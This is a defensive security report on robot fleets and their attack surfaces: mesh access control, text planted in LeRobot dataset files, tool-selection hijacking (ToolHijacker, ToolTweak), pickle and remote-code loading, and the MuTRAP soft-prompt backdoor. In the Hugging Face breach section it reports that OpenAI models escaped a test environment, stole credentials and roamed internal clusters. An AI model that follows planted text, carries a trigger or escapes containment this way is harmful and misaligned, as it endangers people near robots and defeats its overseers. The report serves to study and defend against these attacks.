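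In Zenoh's *Access Control*, each rule covers certain topics, message types and directions, and the builder attaches it to robots by certificate name, user name or network interface. A default setting of "allow" or "deny" applies to any message that no rule matches. Zenoh recommends whichever default needs fewer rules, because checking rules takes time. For a robot, "deny" is safer even if it needs more rules, because a newly added topic stays blocked until someone allows it.

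The choice matters particularly for broad subscriptions. A rule that forbids subscribing to the arm's camera doesn't match a subscription to all topics, because the rule is narrower than the request. Under "allow", the broad subscription goes through, and the subscriber receives the images unless another rule blocks the images themselves. If the builder leaves out the certificate names, the rule matches any certificate, and an entry with no details matches every device. Zenoh applies changes only after a restart, so blocking a stolen certificate by editing a router's list briefly disconnects the other robots that use that router.

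### Whether the mesh is on by default

Robots join the mesh automatically, according to the current documentation. The parameter table in Strands Agents' documentation and the project overview, Strands Labs' *Strands Robots*, both give "True" as the default for the mesh option. Only the Strands Agents post on robots working together differs, and it may describe another version. If builders are unsure, it is safer for them to assume that the mesh is on.

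Whether a robot joins the mesh also depends on which packages are installed. The overview lists Zenoh as an optional extra, while Strands Labs' mesh page includes it in the default installation. If the mesh fails to start, the robot runs without it. A robot could therefore stay off the network for months, then join when somebody installs an extra package for another purpose. Setting the option explicitly for each robot avoids this uncertainty, and a separate switch turns the mesh off for the whole process.

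### The equivalent in ROS 2

By default, ROS 2 programs on the same network find each other and exchange messages without authentication. This causes problems even without an attacker. The robot maker Husarion reports that users with several of its robots in one lab have had two of them listening for speed commands on the same topic.

Separate names and domain numbers prevent such accidents. In a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, two devices publish on the same topic, and a robot receives both streams. After one device switches to domain 42, the robot receives only the other's stream. But a domain number isn't secret, and any device that sets the same number as the robot can exchange messages with it.

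SROS2 is a set of tools that adds security to ROS 2. The builder creates a certificate authority, which issues each program, or group of programs, a key and an identity certificate. The authority also signs a permissions file listing the topics the program may publish or subscribe to, so a compromised robot can't add topics to its own file. Programs check each other's certificates and permissions when they connect, and then encrypt their messages in a way that exposes tampering.

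These protections are off until the builder enables them, in either strict or permissive mode. Strict mode prevents a program without credentials from starting. Permissive mode starts it without protection, so a missing file can leave one program unprotected with little outward sign. When ROS 2 runs over Zenoh, as in Arm's tutorial, Zenoh's own certificates and access lists enforce the restrictions.

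With SROS2 in strict mode, an outside program couldn't have published the forged laser scans in Dorzhiev's experiment. A compromised laser driver still could, because it has permission to publish scans. A program with permission to send speed commands can send any speed, because the permissions cover topics, not the values in the messages.

### Checking values and limiting telemetry

The Strands mesh has the same limit because each robot has one command topic. An access list can control whether the cart may send commands to the arm, but it can't distinguish a request to hold the tray from a request to swing it. The receiving software has to check the message's contents to tell them apart.

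Strands validates every mesh command, and Strands Labs name three fields that an injected instruction might try to misuse. The duration sets how long the policy runs, so too high a value could keep the arm moving long after the job is done. The inference host is the computer that runs the policy and returns motor commands, so an attacker who chooses the host can move the arm without manipulating any model. The model path selects the checkpoint, and an allowlist restricts where the checkpoint can come from.

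General limits like these can't suit every job. A duration that is reasonable for packing a whole order may be far too long for holding a tray. Some limits could come from the equipment. Under the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic and the research institute HHMI Janelia are developing, each device declares its bounds, interlocks and emergency stops. Agents operate within them by default. The standard is still a limited research preview.

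Besides commands, a planner can receive telemetry from other robots. The Strands mesh tool lets an agent subscribe to this telemetry and puts the results into its context. By default, the agent may read only presence, health and safety topics, and the tool blocks other robots' commands, joint states and camera images. This protects privacy and also blocks a route for injected text. If the arm's planner could see the cart's camera images, a hostile bin label would reach it even if the cart didn't repeat the label's text.

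Builders can extend the list of permitted topics, but Strands Labs warns against using wildcards to do so. Extending the list is often unnecessary. For example, if the arm needs to know whether the cart has stopped, ordinary software can read the cart's speed and give the planner a yes or no.

### The same request as text and as a typed command

Strands robots can send each other either kind of request, with a "tell" call for plain language and a "send" call for structured commands. In plain language, the cart's request could be:

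> Bin 14 for order 2207 is in the fixture. Please hold the tray steady for about 20 seconds.

As a typed command, with a fixed set of fields, it could be:

```json
{
  "request": "hold_tray",
  "order": 2207,
  "bin": 14,
  "max_seconds": 20,
  "message_number": 5318,
  "sent_at": "2026-12-05T14:02:07.250Z"
}
```

The sentence has to go to the arm's planner, because only a language model can work out what it means. A further sentence from a bin label would go with it, and the sender, topic and value checks would all let it through. Ordinary software can handle the typed command and reject anything that fails these tests:

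| Field | Test on the arm |
|---|---|
| Request | Is one of a short list, such as hold, release or wait |
| Order | Is open in the operator's system and belongs to this cell |
| Bin | Belongs to the order, and a sensor detects a bin in the fixture |
| Maximum time | Is between 1 and 30 seconds |
| Message number | Is higher than the last one accepted from the cart |
| Time sent | Is no more than a second old |

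The message has no sender field, because the cart could write any name there. The arm identifies the sender from the certificate or signature, or from a topic that only the cart may publish to.

Commands can remain typed values all the way to the motors. Strands Labs supports conventional motion planners that take a target position and orientation as seven numbers and ignore the text instruction. Text injected into the instruction then can't change the movement, although the planner that chooses the target can still be misled into choosing a bad one. Strands also tells these motion planners to ignore fields they don't recognise, so that callers can use the same fields with different planners. But if somebody misspells the name of a force limit, the arm may move without the limit. The receiving software should reject unknown fields before they reach the motion planner.

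Typed commands can't express requests that nobody foresaw, and changing them takes work. The cart could send the arm a sentence telling it to hold the tray until the second fitting clicks into place. To send that request as a typed command, somebody has to define the condition, write a test for it and update both robots. Robots from different makers also need to use the same fields. This may be too slow for a team that changes its work every week.

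A builder who still wants planners to exchange sentences can apply the same rule to those sentences as to bin labels. The arm's planner may then use "the tray is loose on the left" to decide where to look, but the order and the typed request still determine which movements are permitted.

### Emergency stops

The rules for ordinary commands are too strict for an emergency stop. An arm shouldn't ignore a stop because the order number is wrong or the message is two seconds old. Someone may lose a hand if the arm misses a real stop, while a false one only delays work. So the arm should accept stops from more senders than it does other commands, such as every certified device in the cell. The stop message needs no free text or settings, and restarting should take a separate command from the operator.

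Strands Labs' *Device Connect* describes a network layer that supports this separation, and Strands Labs recommend using that layer instead of the built-in mesh. It has one list of callers for commands that change what the robot is doing and another for emergency stops, so a builder can let more callers stop the robot than command it. Both lists allow everyone until the builder fills them in. Without certificates, callers choose their own names, so a caller can get past either list by using an allowed name. The agent's software falls back to the built-in mesh when it finds no Device Connect device, so builders need to secure or disable the mesh as well.

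A wide stop list gives an attacker more ways to halt work. If each device can stop work only in its own cell, one stolen certificate can't halt the whole warehouse, and the operator can keep the fleet-wide stop. In Strands, an agent needs human approval before it sends any stop, so its stop message is too slow to be the main protection for someone standing next to the arm.

A stop message also needs a working network. When Zhan and colleagues switched off the wireless connection of a phone running one of their agents, the phone took 35.7 seconds to become reachable again through a backup cable, and no stop message could have reached the agent during that time. Restoring the network took up nearly all of the delay, since MQTT alone reconnected in about 9 ms. The backup route was a developer's debugging connection, and the researchers expect a phone that switches to a mobile network to recover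 faster.

The arm should therefore stop by itself when it loses contact with the cart during a shared task. The mesh sends two heartbeats a second, so stopping after three missed heartbeats would take about a second and a half. This would also let anyone who can jam the radio stop the arm. The person with a hand in the fixture should also have a physical button that cuts power to the motors without using the network or the planner.

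## Text stored in robot datasets

The arm's planner reads the text in a downloaded dataset before adding its own recordings. That text may be a year old, whereas the arm rejects any command from the cart that is more than a second old. The team has probably never met the text's author, and certificates and access lists on the mesh don't help because the text arrives as a file from a public site.

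LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning, has its own dataset format. According to Hugging Face's *The physical-AI data loop* (2026), the Hub had 1,000 robotics datasets in early 2025 and 60,000 by mid-2026.

### Inside a LeRobot dataset

Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* describes three kinds of content: tables of joint positions and actions, camera video, and a `meta` folder that ties them together. Each recording of the robot doing a task is an episode. Language can sit in five places:

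| Place | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Task file in `meta` | Task sentences, each with a number |
| Episode records in `meta/episodes` | The length and tasks of each episode, and where its frames start in the shared files |
| `meta/info.json` | Field names, data types, frame rate, path patterns and, since 2026, tool descriptions |
| Dataset card | Anything the publisher wants to write |
| Language columns in the data tables | Subtasks, plans, memory, interjections, questions and answers, tool calls |

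The task file comes in two formats. The v3.0 page lists it as `tasks.jsonl` and newer documentation as `tasks.parquet`, so a screening program has to look for both. The card can also contain copies of other files. For example, the card for mateoguaman's *language_table_sim* includes a copy of the info file. The publisher can edit that copy without changing the real file, so an agent that reads the card may get a different description from the one the loading software uses.

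Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), released in July, added the two optional language columns. Before that, each episode had a single task sentence. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) explains that `language_persistent` holds text that stays valid until another row replaces it, such as the current subtask, the plan, a short memory of what has happened, or rephrasings of the task. `language_events` holds text that belongs to one video frame, such as a user's interruption, a question and answer about the image, or a tool call.

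In Hugging Face's example, a robot makes tea. From 13.0 to 21.4 seconds, the subtask is to place the kettle on the front burner, and the memory records that the robot has already picked the kettle up. Each row also has a role, such as user or assistant, and a style that identifies the kind of text.

The new columns can hold far more text than one sentence. Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline* estimates that the company's own annotation program writes up to tens of kilobytes per episode to the persistent column, but a publisher could store more.

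### Tool descriptions in the prompt

A LeRobot dataset's info file can include a list of tool descriptions, each giving a function's name, its purpose and the values it takes. The sample code in Hugging Face's *Tools* passes this list to the model's chat template, which combines it with the messages to form the prompt. Text that the dataset's publisher wrote about a tool can therefore enter the prompt by design. If the dataset lists no tools, LeRobot supplies its own list, which currently contains only `say`, a tool for speaking a sentence aloud.

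An extra tool in the file can teach a model to request a function, but LeRobot doesn't yet include software to carry out the call. In the planned design, software will match each listed tool to code that the builder has registered locally, so a dataset couldn't supply its own code this way. Judging from this design, a dataset could still misdescribe a real local tool, for example by presenting a command that opens the gripper as a harmless status check.

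The descriptions also don't reach every model. PI052, one of LeRobot's language-conditioned policies, has no chat template, so LeRobot converts its `say` calls into marked text instead.

When a team annotates a downloaded dataset with LeRobot's own program, the program keeps the publisher's list of tools. It adds `say` if it is missing but does not change the other entries, so an unwanted tool description remains in the team's new copy.

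### When an agent reads the metadata

An agent that chooses or extends a dataset has an obvious reason to open these files. Some steps between a planted sentence and a robot's behaviour have documentation behind them, and others are inferences:

1. The agent searches the Hub and inspects a dataset. This is documented. Glama's *lerobot mcp* describes a third-party server that offers an agent tools for both jobs.
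2. The publisher's sentences enter the agent's context. This is inferred. Glama's *lerobot inspect dataset metadata* says that the tool summarises the metadata, but notes that its description doesn't specify what the summary includes.
3. The agent follows a planted sentence. This is also inferred. The same server can run LeRobot commands, and LeRobot has a command that runs a policy on a real robot, so a misled agent might not need another tool to do damage.

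Hugging Face's descriptions of the format report no attack tests. Dorzhiev, Ling and colleagues, and Nagaraja and colleagues planted their text on labels, in scenes and among observations, so their success rates don't apply directly to dataset files. The closest evidence comes from software agents, which followed instructions in documents in Lee and Tiwari's tests and mistook tool results for a user's words in tests by Ye and colleagues. An agent that reads a dataset is in a similar position, because it receives clean text without the distance, glare or blur that can keep a robot from reading a sign. But a tool that returns only a short task sentence gives an attacker much less room for instructions than a web page does.

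Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* has an edition for AI assistants, which is a harmless example of instructions in material that a model reads. That edition opens with advice on how to explain the article, including a request for ASCII diagrams. The ordinary edition gives readers a prompt to copy that sends their assistant to the AI edition. A reader who uses the prompt asks for an explanation and may get diagrams because of the request in the file. Hugging Face is entitled to suggest how to explain its own article, but a dataset publisher has no such authority over the packing arm.

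### When a recipe turns text into training examples

Training code needs to know which rows to use and what the model should learn from them. LeRobot puts these choices in a recipe, a configuration file that works as follows:

1. Software picks a video frame at time *t*.
2. A rule in the recipe finds a row relative to that frame, such as the subtask active at *t*.
3. The recipe inserts the row's text into a chat message with a role of user or assistant.
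4. The recipe marks some messages as targets, which the model learns to produce.

In one of Hugging Face's documented examples, the user message contains the task and the assistant message contains the current subtask. PI052's training on this example, also documented, teaches it both to name the subtask and to make the recorded movement.

The consequences of a malicious edit described here are inferences. If someone swapped "large fitting" and "small fitting" in the subtask rows, a policy trained on those rows would probably learn the wrong names, and a general text filter would not flag either phrase. This is data poisoning rather than prompt injection because the error stays in the model's weights after the text is gone. A more careful edit could train the policy to respond to a hidden trigger.

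A recipe fills in the task from the rephrasings in the language column if there are any, and otherwise from the task file. Someone who reviews only the task file may therefore approve a sentence that training never uses and miss the rephrasings used instead. The builder can avoid this by setting the task explicitly, which always takes precedence.

The other detail is that a frame with a matching question about its image always becomes a question example, even if the recipe combines several kinds of example in set proportions. LeRobot's annotation program adds one question per second by default, so at 30 frames per second this affects about one frame in 30. If a publisher attached a question to every frame, such a recipe would produce only question examples from that dataset, and the policy might learn no movements from it. Each question could be ordinary, so the screening program should count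 rows as well as check their text.

### When an annotation model describes what it sees

Writing subtasks by hand is slow. LeRobot's annotation program, `lerobot-annotate`, gives the job to a vision-language model, which watches each episode and fills in the language columns. This creates a possible path from a sign in a filmed scene to stored text:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A deployed robot records continuously and uploads its episodes to the Hub | Documented, as an optional mode |
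| A sign is in view of the camera | Assumed |
| The program puts frames into a grid, and the model describes what it sees | Documented |
| The model includes the sign's words in its description | Inferred |
| The description goes into a second prompt, where the model divides the episode into subtasks | Documented |
| The sign's words influence the subtasks, plan or memory | Inferred |
| The program writes the results into the dataset | Documented |

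The model can evidently read some text in these images, because the program prints the time in the corner of each frame for the model to cite. A sign in the scene may be harder to read, since the default grid is five frames wide, which shrinks everything in each frame. Ling and colleagues found that small text was much less effective. The part of the program that writes questions and answers uses every camera by default, so text outside the main camera's view could enter there.

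If the dataset's task sentence is missing or short, the program by default derives one from the video. It also writes ten rephrasings of the task, so one misleading sign in the footage could affect ten sentences. Turning off the derivation keeps the operator's own sentence.

Some recorders store text without an annotation model. In the sample code in Strands Labs' *Recording & datasets*, the developer supplies a task sentence with every frame, and the recorder then uploads the dataset to the Hub. If a developer instead took that sentence from the planner's current instruction, a misled planner could put injected text into the uploaded dataset, where other robots could read it. This is also an inference.

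Before `lerobot-annotate` writes anything, a validator checks its output. According to Hugging Face, it confirms that:

- events fall on real frames;
- interruptions and spoken replies come in pairs;
- the plan is updated after each interruption;
- answers about images have one of five permitted JSON shapes;
- each row goes in the right column.

The validator also warns about memory rows that don't fall on a subtask boundary. None of these checks compares a sentence with the video, so a false subtask with correct timing would pass. The validator is part of the annotation program, so a pass doesn't cover later edits.

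The program mislabels subtasks often enough that a wrong label doesn't point to an attack, which makes planted errors harder to spot. Hugging Face tested it on 100 episodes in which people had marked 743 subtasks. When a predicted segment matched a human one, the labels agreed 61% of the time. The program did worse on segment boundaries, with an F1 score of 0.197, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the human segments.

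It isn't practical for people to read every model answer. A 30-second episode needs about 50 model calls with the default settings, so 100 episodes need about 5,000. A person who spent five seconds on each answer would need about seven hours. Hugging Face puts the computing cost for 100 such episodes with one camera at roughly $1.20. So software has to check every row, and people can check a sample.

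### Configuration that software executes

Ordinary software, rather than a model, reads some parts of a dataset. For instance, the loader uses path patterns in the info file to find the data and video. A program that handles such values carelessly can open the wrong file or run an attacker's code, even if the planner resists injected instructions.

This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when an attacker used a malicious dataset to break into the servers that process uploads. Elastic, a security company, summarises the two flaws from Hugging Face's later technical timeline:

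- HDF5, a format for large numerical datasets, lets a file refer to raw data stored elsewhere. The attacker used such a reference to make the server return its own files, including source code and secrets.
- Jinja2 is a template engine, which fills values into prepared text. The attacker put an expression in the dataset's configuration, and the server evaluated it as code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes both flaws as ways to run code. The timeline, published later, describes the first flaw as allowing only file reads.

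The server's software processed the reference and the expression without using a language model to interpret them, so neither flaw is prompt injection. OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment. The models collected credentials from the first server and moved into several internal clusters, taking about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, so the breach isn't a known case of poisoned robot data.

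Hugging Face has closed both paths on its own servers, but robot teams also run loading software on their own machines, where a different flaw could have the same effect. The loader should run in an isolated process with no passwords, no access to the robots and no permission to open files outside the dataset's folder. Blocking web addresses alone isn't enough, because after an address allowlist stopped the models from reaching the cloud provider's internal services, they turned to local files.

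### Screening a dataset

For the packing cell, software could check the dataset before any of its text reaches the arm's planner:

| Item | Rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Accept only expected names and data types | An allowed field contains a harmful sentence |
| Length and number of rows | Limit characters per field and rows per second | A short sentence is false |
| Task sentences | Match each one to the team's own list | An approved sentence describes the wrong video |
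| Tool schemas | Take them from local code, and reject stored calls to any other tool | A stored call has a bad value |
| File paths | Reject anything outside the dataset's folder | The software that reads the files has a flaw |
| Dataset card | Extract a few fields, such as licence and robot type | The publisher entered false values |

An agent that can move hardware should not receive raw text from a dataset card. A team that wants help choosing among thousands of datasets can use an agent that has no motor tools and returns only the names of candidates. Software then screens each candidate, and a person decides which one the robot arm may use.

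A closed list of task sentences suits the packing cell, where the arm does perhaps twenty jobs. A strict list removes the varied wording that helps a policy understand people who phrase a request differently, but the team can restore that variety by generating rephrasings of its approved sentences. A laboratory that trains on hundreds of public datasets can't realistically list every task in advance, but it can still limit fields and lengths, keep the text away from agents with motor tools, and test the resulting policy before using it on a real robot.

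Screening a dataset is of little use if its files change afterwards. Hugging Face's loading examples give only a dataset's name, so a team that copies them may get a newer version each time it downloads. The team can prevent this by pinning a revision, which means requesting one specific saved version. Ordinary dataset repositories keep every version, so pinning works for them. But LeRobot can also train directly from the Hub's storage buckets, which Hugging Face defines as non-versioned. For a bucket, the team should keep its own copy of the files and record their checksums.

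Pinning a dataset keeps its files from changing, but the pinned version may already be unsafe. When the team wants a newer version, software can list the changed sentences, tools, paths and row counts for a person to approve, which usually takes much less time than rereading the dataset. The team should also have `lerobot-annotate` upload its results to a new repository, because it writes back to the original if no other repository is named.

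### Screening one task record

The Hub user phildav published *record-test*, a dataset whose task file has a single record, consisting of the number 0 and the sentence "Grasp the black block and put it in the white cup".

Suppose the packing team wants to use this dataset for grasping practice. The record has the two expected fields, a whole number and a string. The sentence is 49 characters long, well under a limit of 100. It isn't on the team's list word for word, so a person reads it, watches a few episodes, and links it to the local task `block_to_cup`. Software pins the version that the person reviewed, `0605d59`, and gives the planner this record:

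```json
{"dataset": 7, "task": "block_to_cup"}
```

The planner receives none of the publisher's wording. Even the dataset's name is now a local number, because account holders choose their own names and could put a message there. The planner can still label new recordings consistently, and software keeps the link to the original files.

Suppose a later version of the dataset adds a short sentence telling the robot to download another checkpoint. The pin keeps that sentence out until the team updates to the new version. If the team reviews the update first, the new text appears in the list of changes and doesn't match the approved sentence, even if it is under 100 characters.

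A publisher could instead leave the sentence unchanged and replace the videos with ones in which the robot puts the block beside the cup. Every text check would pass. The list of changes would show new video files, but somebody would have to watch them, or test the trained policy with a real block and cup, to find the problem.

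## Model descriptions and checkpoints from public hubs

In the packing cell, the arm keeps dropping fittings of a new shape. Its planner searches the hub for a checkpoint that can grasp them and reads the names, tags and model cards in the results. A model card is the page where a publisher describes a model. The planner then picks a checkpoint, loads it and uses it to move the arm.

Running a checkpoint from a public hub on a real arm can take a single command. In one example from Hugging Face, the command specifies a checkpoint on the Hub, the arm, its two cameras and a task, and the checkpoint then controls the arm for 30 seconds. The command doesn't specify a version of the checkpoint.

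A bad checkpoint can cause harm in three ways:

- its description persuades the planner to choose it, which is prompt injection if the text works as an instruction;
- the publisher's code runs on the robot's computer during loading, which is an ordinary software attack;
- the weights work normally at first and misbehave later, which is a backdoor if a hidden trigger causes it.

An attacker can combine these attacks. For example, a persuasive model card may lead the planner to load a repository whose code then takes over the computer. But each attack requires a different check, and passing one doesn't show that a model would pass the other two.

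### What the planner reads

Tags and other metadata have a fixed format, so software can check a licence or robot type against a list, but model cards are free text. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a card. The median card had 238 words, more than enough for a planted instruction, and the longest had about 2.8 million.

Snyk's *hugging-face-evaluation* (2026) is a security audit of a published agent skill, a packaged set of instructions that teaches an agent to do a job. The skill's required workflow downloads model cards and leaderboards written by outsiders, and the agent may then take their text into its context. Snyk rated the skill a medium risk for indirect prompt injection, but the audit reports no attack made this way.

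### Descriptions that win the selection

The closest experiments concern software agents that choose among tools. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called ToolHijacker on agents that choose in two steps. A retriever first finds the tool descriptions most similar to the task, and a language model then picks one of them. A malicious description has to get through both steps, so one part closely matches the kind of request the attacker targets and the other influences the model's choice.

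In Shi and colleagues' study, the attacker can't see the other tools or query the target's retriever or model. The attacker therefore builds a stand-in system with invented requests and tools, and improves the malicious tool's description until the stand-in reliably picks that tool. The researchers tested the resulting descriptions on eight language models and four retrievers, and counted an attack as successful if the agent selected the attacker's tool for the chosen task.

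With Llama 3.3 70B as the stand-in and GPT-4o as the target, the attack succeeded 96.43% of the time on MetaTool, a benchmark of software tools. The malicious description reached the shortlist every time. Defences did badly:

- Against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, one version of the attack still succeeded 99.71% of the time.
- A detector that looks for unnatural wording missed 85.71% of the malicious descriptions from that version when set to flag fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

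The attack can also work without an obvious command. *ToolTweak* (2025) repeatedly edited a tool's name and description, raising its selection rate from about 20%, the rate expected from an even choice among five equivalent tools, to as much as 81%. Paraphrasing the descriptions and filtering out unnatural wording both reduced the bias. Filtering worked better here than it did for Shi and colleagues, but the two attacks produce different texts, and a filter for odd wording can detect little in a fluent description.

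*Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which attractive but valid metadata made agents prefer malicious tools, even when the prompt included defensive instructions. It also compares tool registries to markets where buyers can't judge quality. If nobody can verify tool descriptions, they may become uninformative.

These experiments involved software agents and tools, not a robot choosing a checkpoint, so their success rates don't transfer directly. A hub's search may rank models by downloads or keywords instead of similarity to the task, which would make an unknown checkpoint less likely to reach the shortlist. But an attacker can write much more text in a model card than in a short tool description. The basic weakness is the same, because the planner compares candidates using text that their own publishers wrote.

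Human approval helps only if the person sees more than the model's description. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) describes an interface that shows the tool's name, server and description before the user approves a call. A crude demand to always choose this tool would look suspicious there, but a fluent false claim about grasping small fittings would not. The approval screen should therefore also show facts that software has collected, such as the publishing account, the exact version, the file formats and the results of the team's own trial.

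Shi and colleagues cite studies in which a tool server changed its description after an agent had approved it. A publisher can also rewrite a model card after it is approved, so an approval should apply to one saved version of the repository, including its card.

### Code that runs while a model loads

*MalTool* (2026) points out that research on malicious tools has focused on getting agents to select them and largely neglected their code. Malicious code in a checkpoint can run before the robot first moves.

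One route is remote code, meaning Python files that a publisher stores next to the weights. Some models need them because they use new kinds of layers that the standard library can't build from a configuration file. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, explain what happens when a user allows this:

1. The program asks the library for a model by name.
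2. The library downloads the weights and certain Python files from the repository.
3. It imports those files, which runs their code with all the privileges of the program that asked.
4. The code builds the model, along with anything else its author included.

In the packing cell, that program may hold the hub password and a connection to the arm. Siddiq and colleagues examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs, while Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026. Most models therefore probably don't need remote code, so blocking it by default should cause a typical team little trouble.

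The other route is unsafe deserialization. Deserialization turns a saved file back into objects in memory. Pickle, Python's usual format for this, stores a small program that rebuilds the object, and that program can call almost any Python function. A pickle file can therefore run an attacker's command when a user loads it, even if that user has refused to run remote code.

In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. About 21% offered no other model format, including more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. So a model from a well-known publisher can still come in an unsafe format.

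There are several defences, each with a gap:

| Defence | How it works | What Kellas and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Looks for known dangerous functions | Two models they built got past two leading scanners |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows only a short list of functions | It can't load at least one model in 15.4% of 1,426 pickle-only repositories |
| PickleBall, their own loader | Works out which functions a given library's models need, and allows only those | It blocked all 84 malicious models but also rejected about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones |
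| SafeTensors | Stores only the weights | Many repositories keep an old pickle copy next to it |

Developers are tempted to switch off the restricted loader when it refuses to load a model. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a text-processing library whose developers did this to keep its own models working.

A file that looks like plain data can also be dangerous. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loaders and sharing tools advertised as secure, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code. Keras, a popular machine-learning library, describes models in JSON, and some of the flaws were in its "safe mode". The paper's survey also found that labels like "safe mode" made users trust the settings. SafeTensors leaves less room for mistakes than these formats because it doesn't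 try to rebuild a whole model.

As with the Hugging Face breach, none of this is prompt injection, because the Python interpreter runs the code regardless of how the planner interprets the model card. The checkpoint loader needs the same isolation as the dataset loader.

### The flaw in LeRobot's policy server

CVE-2026-25874 is a related flaw in LeRobot that attackers can exploit without a model from a hub. LeRobot can run a large policy on a separate computer, called a policy server, which receives the robot's observations and sends back actions. The robot and the server both used pickle to read messages sent over a connection with no authentication or encryption. According to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), anyone who could reach either one over the network could run commands on it. VulnCheck gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

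The Hacker News reports that Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck confirmed the attack on LeRobot version 0.4.3. Another researcher had reported the same flaw in December 2025, and the LeRobot team replied in January that this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. The team said LeRobot had until then been mainly a research and prototyping tool. Lobstein found it ironic that Hugging Face had created SafeTensors because pickle is dangerous, yet comments in LeRobot's code suppressed a tool's warnings about pickle.

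Public records don't confirm a fix:

- In April 2026, The Hacker News described the flaw as unpatched, with a fix planned for version 0.6.0.
- On June 23, VulnCheck's record listed every version up to 0.5.1 as affected.
- On July 7, Hugging Face released version 0.6.0 with an announcement that mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this flaw.
- On July 16, the vulnerability database entry OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) still gave 0.5.1 as the last affected version and named no fixed one.

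The OSV entry is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0, but its upper limit is the same as in the June record, which predates that version. Teams should therefore check whether their installed version still uses pickle on network messages, and should keep the policy server off any shared network until they know.

Upgrading may also be inconvenient, because version 0.6.0 replaced the GR00T N1.5 policy with N1.7. Hugging Face tells anyone who still needs N1.5 to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1, which has a known critical flaw. A team that follows this advice has to restrict access to the server in some other way.

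### Weights with a hidden trigger

A checkpoint can contain a backdoor even if it has an accurate model card, a safe file format and no extra code. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University built such a backdoor for robot planners in *MuTRAP* (2025).

The planners use a general language model that stays unchanged on a server. To adapt it to household tasks, a developer trains a soft prompt, a small set of numbers placed before every request, which was 64 tokens long in these tests. The attacker either supplies the training data or does the training. First, an optimiser finds unusual words that tend to produce the malicious plan. The attacker then mixes examples containing these trigger words into the normal training data, so that the trained soft prompt produces normal plans unless a trigger appears.

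Al Nahian and colleagues tested two triggers on each of seven open models, which had from under 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Attack success ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The measure gives partial credit, so a plan with two of three malicious steps counts as two thirds of a success. If the attack has three malicious steps, a score of 97.3% means that at least 92% of the plans contained all three. Without a trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared.

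They also ran plans for six ordinary tasks without triggers in a household simulator. The table compares backdoored planners with ones trained on clean data.

| Model | Average success: clean, backdoored | Petting the cat: clean, backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 53.2%, 56.8% | 76.9%, 49.2% |
| GPT-J 6B | 37.4%, 44.5% | 38.5%, 46.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8%, 70.7% | 78.4%, 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama 8B | 49.9%, 52.2% | 73.8%, 36.9% |
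| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.9%, 48.1% | 50.7%, 47.6% |

The backdoored planners scored slightly higher on average, so a team comparing overall scores might well choose one. Scores on individual tasks varied a lot in both directions. A team that cared mainly about one task might notice a drop, but it would look like ordinary variation between training runs.

In a demonstration, a real arm carried out a plan to cut a toy hand with a toy knife after a trigger word was added to a request to serve an apple. The demonstration shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but gives no success rate for physical robots. The study covers only household planning and no proprietary models. The infected model is a planner, whereas the packing arm is looking for a policy that produces motor commands.

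The attacker still has to get the trigger into the request. If software matches each request to a fixed list of tasks, a strange word in the operator's sentence never reaches the planner. Al Nahian and colleagues didn't test triggers on labels or in messages. If those worked too, one printed word could set off the plan, and a filter for hidden instructions would miss it because it isn't an instruction.

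Ordinary trials are unlikely to include the trigger, but a team can look for a backdoor by adding random odd words to ordinary tasks. Words that weren't triggers set off the malicious plan in 2.5% of cases in a test with ten triggers and 1.6% in a test with twenty. At the 2.5% rate, a hundred independent trials would expose the backdoor about 92% of the time. These rates come from GPT2-Large, a small, old model, and a better attacker could lower them, so finding no backdoor this way would be only weak evidence of safety.

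### Judging the plan

Some of the same researchers then developed *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence that examines plans instead of weights. *PROTEA* uses a second language model as a judge. It first removes objects unrelated to the plan. The judge then evaluates each action in turn, along with the earlier actions and the current state of the room. If the judge accepts the action, another model call updates the state. This is meant to catch harm spread over several steps, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into the coffee maker.

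The tests used 750 ordinary household plans with 91 kinds of harmful behaviour inserted into them. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge caught.

When they saw the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral and Phi-4 caught only 79%, 53% and 51% of malicious plans. PROTEA substantially improved all three. It didn't help the other three judges:

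| Judge | Whole plan: precision, recall | PROTEA: precision, recall | False alarms with PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902, 0.940 | 0.807, 0.924 | About twice as many |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963, 0.855 | 0.754, 0.856 | More than eight times as many |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929, 0.955 | 0.689, 0.946 | About six times as many |

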